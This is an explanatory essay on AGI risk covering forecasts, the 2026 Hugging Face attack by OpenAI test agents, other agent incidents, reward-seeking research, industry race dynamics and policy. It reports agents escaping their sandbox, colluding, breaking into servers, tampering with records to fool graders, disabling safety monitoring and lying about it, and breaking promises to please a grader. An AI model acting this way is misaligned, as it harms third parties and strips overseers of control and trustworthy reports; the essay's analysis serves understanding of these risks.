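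Extrapolating from past progress doesn't settle the question. According to Anthropic, the best Claude model could do software tasks that took people about four minutes in March 2024, 90 minutes a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. If task length keeps doubling every four months, it will reach about 1,300 hours by mid-2028, or more than seven months of full-time work. If it returns to its earlier pace of doubling every seven months, it will reach only about 170 hours, or one month of full-time work. Chan and colleagues tentatively expect AI to be able to do research projects lasting months by mid-2028. They think people should take seriously the possibility that all AI research will be automated by then, though they don't predict it.

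Disagreement about the feedback loop can by itself put AGI forecasts decades apart. Two forecasters might agree in December 2026 that AGI is 20 years away at the current pace. One expects no acceleration and forecasts late 2046. The other expects AI research to become ten times as fast at the start of 2029. Two of the 20 years' work would be done by then, and the other 18 would take less than two years, so she forecasts late 2030.

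## Whether today's AI systems show the predicted dangers

If the argument that AI could escape human control is right, weaker systems should show traces of unintended goals and power-seeking well before any machine could threaten humanity. People can check for these traces now, regardless of when AGI arrives.

| If the argument is right, weaker systems should | It would count against the argument if |
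|---|---|
| Chase a high score even when that isn't what their developers want | This became rarer as training went on |
| Go after access and resources that nobody told them to get | They stopped when a task turned out to be impossible |
| Behave better when they expect someone to check | They behaved the same either way |
| Become harder to correct as they become more capable | Fixes that worked on weak models kept working on strong ones |

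Good behaviour is harder to interpret than bad behaviour, because an agent with bad goals might behave well during a test. But if good behaviour were no evidence of safety, no result could count against the argument. Suppose a safe model passes a test 90% of the time, and a dangerous model passes it 60% of the time by hiding its goals. Someone who starts out thinking the two are equally likely should lower the chance of danger from 50% to 40% after a pass, and raise it to 80% after a failure.

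### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. It gave tens of thousands of agents exercises from a set of 898 called ExploitGym. The agents had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products. 198 of the exercises had never been solved by any of its models, and many exercises in the set are impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to have no internet access got online and broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems.

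OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to exchange messages. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

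According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents in two and a half days, or one every 12 seconds. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. They also compromised credentials on four other platforms, though OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't realise how significant this was.

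The agents gained nothing from attacking Hugging Face. Most had already found the right answer to their exercise by cheating. They attacked largely to learn more about OpenAI's grading program, because they mistakenly believed it would also check how they had found the answer.

### What the agents wrote while they did it

These models write out their reasoning before they act, so the investigators could read it. Agents often noted that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Over 90% of the agents using the message channel during the main attack joined in. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. Between three and six considered alerting a person, but none did.

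The attack fits one part of instrumental convergence well. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, and 66 as also showing a broader interest in credentials and shared computers that might be useful. Nobody had told the agents to acquire any of this.

The agents' behaviour doesn't fit the prediction about self-preservation well. Some agents ran experiments that would probably end their own run or make them fail their own exercise, because the results might help other agents. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication came from training agents to work in teams. If so, agents' goals depend a good deal on how developers train them, and we can't infer those goals from a general theory.

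The investigators found little sign of agents hiding their actions from people. At least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% did so in small tests, but their stated reason was always to fool the automatic grader. The investigators may have missed something, because they had far too much material to read themselves and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

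Their investigation did not cover how training produced this behaviour. OpenAI's own review found that attempts to probe restricted systems became more common during one of the training runs used to create the research model, and that training then reinforced them. Unauthorised communication also increased.

### Was it an isolated case?

Before this summer, the best-known evidence came from staged tests. In 2025, models from several companies blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reported four more kinds of failure, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A sceptic could reasonably reply that a model in a fictional scenario may just be continuing the story, but that objection doesn't apply to the Hugging Face case, which involved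 real servers.

Other incidents also involved real systems. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In June one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German wiki to exchange messages and impersonated its administrator. It also describes agents that invented human identities to manipulate people during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute.

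The most worrying cases may be two that OpenAI disclosed on 20 October. Agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it to people. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The agent's false denial comes closer to the concealment the argument predicts than anything the investigators found in July.

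Anthropic has had similar trouble. In October, it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In an assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

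Most misbehaviour by today's AI systems is mundane. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. Fortune (2026) reported that METR couldn't confidently measure GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities because the model tried to cheat so often.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints from users about AI agents. An AI classifier rated about 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people rarely post about an agent that did what they asked, so we can't use the collection to estimate how common misbehaviour is. The complaints do suggest that it happens outside developers' laboratories too.

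### Did the agents go rogue?

Amodei (2026) thinks the July attack was an early form of the danger the argument describes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his call for slower AI development, he says that more capable agents with the same misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. Soares told The Star (*When AI goes rogue*, 2026) that the agents had committed serious crimes on their own initiative, and called this "GPT's first felony".

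Hattiangadi and colleagues reject the word "rogue" and say that the models have no intentions. They point out that reward hacking occurs even in Roomba vacuum cleaners, and that a slightly more capable Roomba could hardly destroy humanity. The computer scientist Cal Newport adds that OpenAI built these agents to break into computers. He thinks the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness.

*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) makes a more philosophical argument, that the fear of rogue AI rests on a contradiction. The feared machine is intelligent enough to do almost anything, yet can't notice that it is carrying out a command in an absurd way. Archer and Suhendra think a truly general intelligence would step back and question the command. In their view, language models can't do this because they are "plot extenders", which continue whatever story they are in. They conclude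 that the July attack shows the limits of the models' generality.

The agents' written reasoning is a problem for this argument. Several agents questioned what they were doing, and a few changed course. Archer and Suhendra could answer that a model writing about its doubts is only extending another plot, but then the distinction doesn't help us predict what the model will do next. A model can also recognise that a command is absurd without caring that it is.

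The Roomba comparison has a similar weakness, because the damage from reward hacking evidently grows with ability. A Roomba that cheats is harmless because it can do very little, whereas the July agents cheated by breaking into another company. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it means the model developed malicious goals. His distinction seems the most accurate way to use the word.

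The two sides expect different things from more capable models. Amodei expects the same behaviour to do more damage unless safety work catches up. His deadline falls between March and September 2027, so people can check his prediction then. If the tool reading is right, the damage should depend mainly on how much access companies give their agents and how closely they watch them. A company that limited its agents' access and watched them closely enough could then build much more capable agents without worse incidents.

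OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* offers some evidence for the second view, saying that the safeguards on OpenAI's released products would have flagged what the agents did. ndurner's *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t* adds that developers have already solved a smaller version of the problem, models cheating on coding tests, and can be expected to fix each new one. But METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that "solved" is too strong. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, and supervision is less reassuring if agents sometimes weaken it. ndurner also warns that a less controllable successor could hide behind this kind of cheating.

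### Do models learn to please their graders?

It is hard to tell from incidents why a model behaves as it does. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend will act just like one whose goal is to score well with its grader, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to distinguish between these goals.

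The researchers gave models false beliefs. For each belief, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as invented memos and news articles, and trained a copy of the model on them. For example, one copy might learn that OpenAI's grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code while users prefer double ones, and another copy might learn the reverse. If each copy then wrote code in the style it had learned the grader prefers, the model was following the grader's supposed preference over the users'.

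Højmark and colleagues compared four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a single training run. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two of the others, such as users and leadership, so later versions weren't just responding more strongly to whatever they had read.

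They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
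|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the false documents, so they don't explain the 87%. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep the promise, even though its developers supposedly wanted the task finished. Its honesty in that test depended on what it predicted would earn a reward.

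A model that is honest because it believes testers reward honesty may stop being honest when it thinks nobody is grading it, so good test results are less reassuring than they seem.

The study has serious limits. It covers one training run of a model that is now old, and these versions hadn't had the safety training that released models get. The tasks were mostly short, and on two of the four main coding tests the increase was small or uncertain. Training a model on false documents might also change it in unintended ways. But a separate result makes the main finding more plausible. Redwood Research had trained two other models to cheat on coding tests, and both sided with the grader more than the originals did. In the clearer case, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

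### Can developers fix these failures?

Some failures can be reduced. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. If AI can speed up safety research in this way, safety needn't fall behind as AI progress gets faster.

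Anthropic notes that the tests are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that nobody checked whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The second gap matters a lot because further training made o3 side more with its grader. The agents also knew which failures to look for. Developers can't train away a failure they haven't found, and Anthropic's pre-release checks missed the failure behind its own incidents.

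Another partial remedy is to tell a model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so taking it doesn't teach the model to defy its developers. Højmark and colleagues cite several studies in which this reduced wider misbehaviour, and one in which the model still learned some bad habits.

### How much this tells us about human survival

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes disagreement among its specialists about how likely a loss of control is, but broad agreement that the systems of the time lacked the necessary abilities and that AI was improving at relevant ones, such as working autonomously. The report came out in February, before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack is a reason to take the improvement seriously, but it wasn't a loss of control in the report's sense, because OpenAI could regain control by stopping the runs.

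The agents also depended completely on computers that other people ran. Early on 12 July a large share of them stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the agents had ended their runs, and the attack faded. To threaten humanity, agents would have to keep running after their developer tried to shut them down, and then defeat everyone else who tried to stop them. They would also need a goal that lasted beyond a single exercise, whereas the July agents were mostly trying to pass a test.

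Carlsmith's calculation shows roughly how much the evidence should change our estimate of the risk. The events of 2026 bear most directly on his premise that safe agents are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use. Raising that premise from 40% to 60% would lift the updated estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 7.9% to 11.9%. That increase is considerable, but the new figure still relies on Carlsmith's guesses about how much damage such agents would do and whether people would then stop them. An attack that did little lasting damage is weak evidence about either.

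## Whether the AGI goal has helped safety research or fed a race

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agents got into other organisations' computers. The founders of both companies were afraid of what AGI might do, and the same fear motivated much of the research that now helps people understand such incidents.

### From a small institute to the biggest AI companies

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to speed up the development of advanced AI. He soon began to worry that it could be dangerous, and from 2005 the institute looked for ways to manage the risk. The institute was tiny, and in 2011 its offices were four apartments in Berkeley.

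Its conferences had more influence than its size suggests. The investor Peter Thiel helped pay for the Singularity Summit, a yearly meeting on the future of AI. Legg and Hassabis used the 2010 summit to approach him about funding DeepMind, which they were founding with Mustafa Suleyman, and he invested. In 2011, Legg said he considered AI the greatest risk of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease.

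Google bought DeepMind in 2014, a few months before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Elon Musk recommended the book, said AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for safety research. In a May 2015 email that a later lawsuit made public, Sam Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first. Musk helped found OpenAI that December.

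OpenAI's founders also worried about who would control AGI. In 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and that the structure Musk wanted for OpenAI could make Musk a dictator instead. Musk left the board in 2018. In 2023 he signed the open letter asking laboratories to pause and founded another competitor, xAI.

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he thought the chance of disaster depended on how people built AI, rather than being fixed. He therefore thought a careful company could make the whole industry safer by setting an example.

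### Which research problems came from imagining AGI

Some problems that safety researchers study would have come up even if nobody had thought about AGI, but others made little sense until people imagined machines much more capable than the ones they had.

| Problem | Where it came from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Getting an agent to accept correction or shutdown | Imagining AGI | Soares and colleagues wrote about it in 2015, when no AI could have resisted |
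| Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor | Mostly imagining AGI | Judging a program too long for anyone to read |
| Catching a system that behaves well only during tests | Imagining AGI | Hubinger and colleagues described it in 2019, years before models could tell that they were in a test |
| Reward hacking | Both | In 2016 an OpenAI agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting targets and never finished the race |
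| Coping with unfamiliar conditions | Ordinary machine learning | A medical program that fails on another hospital's scans |
| Resisting misleading inputs | Ordinary machine learning | In 2013 researchers fooled image-recognition programs with changes too small for people to see |

In 2016 people could easily check most of what AI produced, so supervising it was rarely difficult. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) still listed supervision as a problem, alongside more ordinary ones such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to.

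Two years later Irving, Paul Christiano and Amodei proposed a method called debate, in which two copies of an AI argue in front of a human judge. Suppose one copy says that a program of a million lines is secure. The judge can't read it all but can check a single line, so the other copy can win by pointing to one that would let an attacker in. The method works only if lies are easier to expose than to defend, which may not be true if the flaw involves thousands of lines or if both copies hide it.

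Debate is one of the methods in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Google DeepMind published in April 2025. The plan has two lines of defence against misaligned AGI. The first is to train the model to have acceptable goals, with other AI systems helping people judge its work. The second, in case this fails, is to limit the model's access and monitor it constantly, like an employee who might be a spy. The plan is mainly for AI at about the level of the top 1% of skilled adults, and many of its methods are still research problems.

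Imagining AGI could also lead researchers astray. MIRI spent years on the mathematics of idealised rational agents, and little of it has been useful for training language models. By 2024 the institute had made policy and public communication its priority and was calling for an international halt.

### What the goal did for safety

The best argument for the AGI goal is that it got people to work on some problems early. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute used Musk's money to fund 37 research projects, when hardly any company was losing customers because of unsafe AI. METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research also exist largely because their founders and donors expected more capable AI to be dangerous. These groups supplied much of the best evidence about the July attack and about models that tailor their behavior to their graders. If the founders and donors had waited for an attack, nobody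 outside OpenAI would have had much practice at investigating one.

Companies would have worked on some of these problems anyway. A business won't keep paying for an agent that deletes its files, so developers have a commercial reason to fix that. They have much less reason to check whether a model behaves well only when a task looks like a test, since customers may never notice. The AGI goal has probably made the most difference to research on hidden failures like this.

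Safety research has also helped make AI more profitable. In 2017 Christiano, Legg, Amodei and others trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking people which of two short clips looked more like one. About 900 answers were enough, and nobody had to define a backflip. The researchers hoped to use the method to teach machines goals that are hard to write down. When OpenAI applied it to language models, people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. OpenAI also used the method to train ChatGPT, which it released in 2022.

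That product set off much of the competition that safety researchers now worry about. Christiano has argued that somebody else would soon have developed the method, which is plausible because companies badly wanted models that did what users asked. If he is right, the research did little to speed up the race, but it also brought the safety benefits only slightly sooner.

### How worried people ended up competing

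Altman argued in his email that if somebody is going to build AGI anyway, it had better be somebody careful. People have since used this argument to justify several companies. Whether it is right depends on how much the new company makes everyone else hurry.

Suppose one company is going to build AGI, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. A more careful group, whose AGI would carry a 10% chance, could start a rival company with a one-in-three chance of finishing first. If nothing else changes, the overall risk falls to 16.7%. But if competition makes both companies hurry and raises their risks by a quarter, to 25% and 12.5%, the overall risk is 20.8%, slightly higher than if the careful group had stayed out.

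The founders also have to judge how careful they are, and they have an obvious reason to judge themselves generously. OpenAI's founders didn't trust Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Musk didn't trust any of them, but they can't all have been more careful than the others.

Amodei replies that competition can also spread good habits, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works better if Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

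There is some evidence for his view. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023 setting out the precautions it would take as its models became more dangerous, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within eight months. But in 2022 Anthropic had finished an early version of Claude and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race, which began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

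Talk of a race can do harm too. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who study the effects of AI at Cambridge, warned in 2018 that it could encourage people to cut corners on safety and make cooperation harder, even if nobody was racing. Such talk has a precedent in the Cold War, when John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, although the United States was ahead.

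Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that America was leading China "by a lot", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A country with a big lead can give up some of that lead to work on safety. Trump instead promised to keep the lead, and he opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

### Why a vague promise attracts investors

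Rivalry between founders wouldn't have gone far without investors. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI attracts investors partly because its promise is vague. With ordinary hype, a company promises something fairly soon, and people are disappointed if it doesn't arrive. With what he calls deep hype, companies promise to transform civilisation at some uncertain date, which is nearly impossible to check.

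A treatment such as insulin has a definite purpose, so everyone can see if it fails. But AGI could mean a cure for cancer to one investor and an end to paying office workers to another. If one of these hopes fades, a company developing AGI can emphasise the other.

Belsunces Gonçalves thinks this suits venture capital firms, which invest in young companies and accept many losses for a small chance of an immense payoff. These firms also like to present themselves as guardians of humanity's long-term future, which can make a dangerous gamble look like a duty. He thinks this gives private investors too much influence over a decision that democratic governments should make.

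His theory explains why a concern for safety needn't deter investors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This shows that a company can raise the possibility of human extinction and still expect people to buy its shares. The warning isn't proof of a marketing plan, because companies have to tell investors about serious risks.

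However, the paper is a theoretical study of what AGI's promoters say. It doesn't measure how much investment came in because of AGI and how much came in because businesses were already paying for chatbots and coding tools. Its claim that AGI isn't technically feasible also looks weaker after a year in which AI proved several famous conjectures, giving investors results to consider as well as promises.

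### Do the companies' plans match their goal?

A company that expects to build AGI should have a convincing plan for controlling it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would try to work out, within four years, how to align superintelligence. The team lasted less than a year, and its two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

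The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest attempt to compare the companies. Seven reviewers looked at 37 indicators in six areas and graded each area against an absolute standard, so all the companies could have passed or all could have failed. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

| Company | Overall | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
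| Anthropic | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

On existential safety, the reviewers credited some useful efforts, such as Google DeepMind's promises to monitor its models, but judged these efforts "entirely inadequate". They also doubted two methods that companies rely on heavily, examining a model's internal workings and reading its written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". They found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and they couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind, apart from its executives, could stop a release.

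The Future of Life Institute isn't neutral. It published the 2023 letter asking for a pause, and it wants the index to put pressure on companies' reputations. Jaan Tallinn, one of its founders, led Anthropic's first big funding round, and Anthropic got the best overall grade. The reviewers set the grades rather than the institute, but they include Russell and Krueger, who had warned for years that AI could cause human extinction. So the grades are best read as the opinion of well-informed people who were already worried about AI. The evidence also ends on 3 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and the companies' responses to it.

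According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. This finding doesn't depend much on the reviewers' opinions. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. If every company waits for the others, none will pause, which is what the promises were supposed to prevent. This also weakens the case for a "Race to the Top", because the companies seem to have copied one another in backing away from their promises.

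### Coxon, Amodei and the argument over slowing down

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he said the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he didn't dismiss it as fake. He said researchers who could see the danger carried on because they feared a competitor would get ahead.

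Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any shares, so he had nothing to gain from exaggerating its power, though he still had a stake in OpenAI. He had worked there for only four months and hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with rivals, but he expected that it might, since "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also described "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which people could use to justify pushing ahead.

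Coxon's account was therefore better evidence of the mood inside the companies than of any particular failure. Stronger evidence came later that month, when, as Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from people inside the company months before its agents broke into other organisations' computers.

Amodei also called for slower development that September. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous agents. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that models can deceive people and break into computers, Amodei thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

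1. AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and work out how to check that everyone complies.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In the November follow-up, Amodei calls a complete halt to training models infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be made safe.

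The follow-up also proposes a law with a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will voluntarily try a shorter version, waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) reports that the company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to improve security. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

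Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, was appalled by how short the 14-day wait was. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that nobody will be able to stop the AI after six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. He compares Anthropic to someone driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 85 instead of stopping the car.

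On the same assumption, waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 360 to 540 days, or about a year to a year and a half, which is close to what Amodei says researchers need. So the proposed law might give researchers enough time by his standard, but Anthropic's voluntary version wouldn't. Both versions would also delay research by less than their totals suggest, because a company can keep doing research with its previous model while it waits. The 14 days are more useful for testing a new model before it starts to influence its successors.

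Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop unilaterally and raise awareness, a position called SURA. He believes that anyone on track to destroy the world must take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Alexander has argued against SURA. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have criticised Alexander's argument.

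The earlier example helps explain why people who share the same fears disagree about this. With both companies hurrying, the risk was 20.8%. If the careful company quits, the risk rises to 25% if its rival keeps hurrying and falls to 20% if the rival relaxes. So even if starting the careful company was a mistake, closing it could be another. Stopping makes sense if it would slow the others down, for example by frightening governments into acting. Nobody knows whether it would, but a leading company that shut down its main business because it feared human extinction would be very hard to ignore.

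Amodei's case for continuing also depends on careful companies being able to make AI safe. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, which makes the complaint hard to dismiss.

### What politicians did about it

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. Basu describes it as self-regulation. Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the problem as more or less solved, but Amodei told reporters the accord was only a start.

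Six days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a much stricter bill. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval before releasing an advanced system. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison for some violations. Several people who work at AI companies supported the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, but it had little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress.

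The bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also ban systems with certain warning signs, evidently because a regulator must act before knowing whether a system meets the second condition. These signs include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions.

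This makes the ban easier to apply but perhaps far too broad. The agent that lied about weakening OpenAI's monitoring shows that today's models can already deceive people, so a strict reading could outlaw products that millions of people use. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

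Casar said that some people, including some in the industry, objected to an American pause without a similar agreement abroad. The United States and China took a small step towards such an agreement that same week, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), they agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither commitment limits what anyone may build, but the channel could be valuable if one country's AI agents attacked the other's computers and the first country's government needed to explain quickly that this wasn't an act of war.

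The two governments used different names for the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government announcing an "AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and has ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The American government's term for AI therefore now covers both chatbots and the technology Sanders wants to ban.

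Sanders compares the task with the nuclear agreements that Ronald Reagan made with Mikhail Gorbachev. Earlier in the year, Anthropic also cited treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model for slowing or pausing AI, Scientific American reported. Those treaties worked partly because inspectors could count missiles and watch soldiers destroy them. Inspectors could also find the largest data centres, which use as much electricity as a city, but they couldn't tell from the outside whether a company was using the chips to answer customers' questions or to train a more dangerous model.

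## Whether worry about AGI draws attention from present harms

In September 2026 American politicians spent weeks arguing about superintelligence. Many people who want to put present harms first had feared this. In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes this line.

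Talk of AGI could draw public concern, money, research and legislation away from present harms. Showing that it does requires evidence that present harms get less than they otherwise would, not just that AGI gets a lot of attention. Such evidence is hard to get without an experiment.

### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run online in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI threatening humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone.

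Participants then rated AI's capability to cause each kind of harm, the likelihood of the harm within ten years, and its impact if it happened, though only the third experiment asked for all three ratings. The table shows how the headlines about existential threats changed people's ratings. The last column gives the probability of an effect at least this large arising by chance, adjusted for the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

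| Rating | Experiment | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | First | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
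| | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If fear of extinction displaced other worries, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen, but only one did. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop didn't reappear in the larger third experiment, whose results make a real drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely, based on a calculation from the published figures. Participants in that experiment also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

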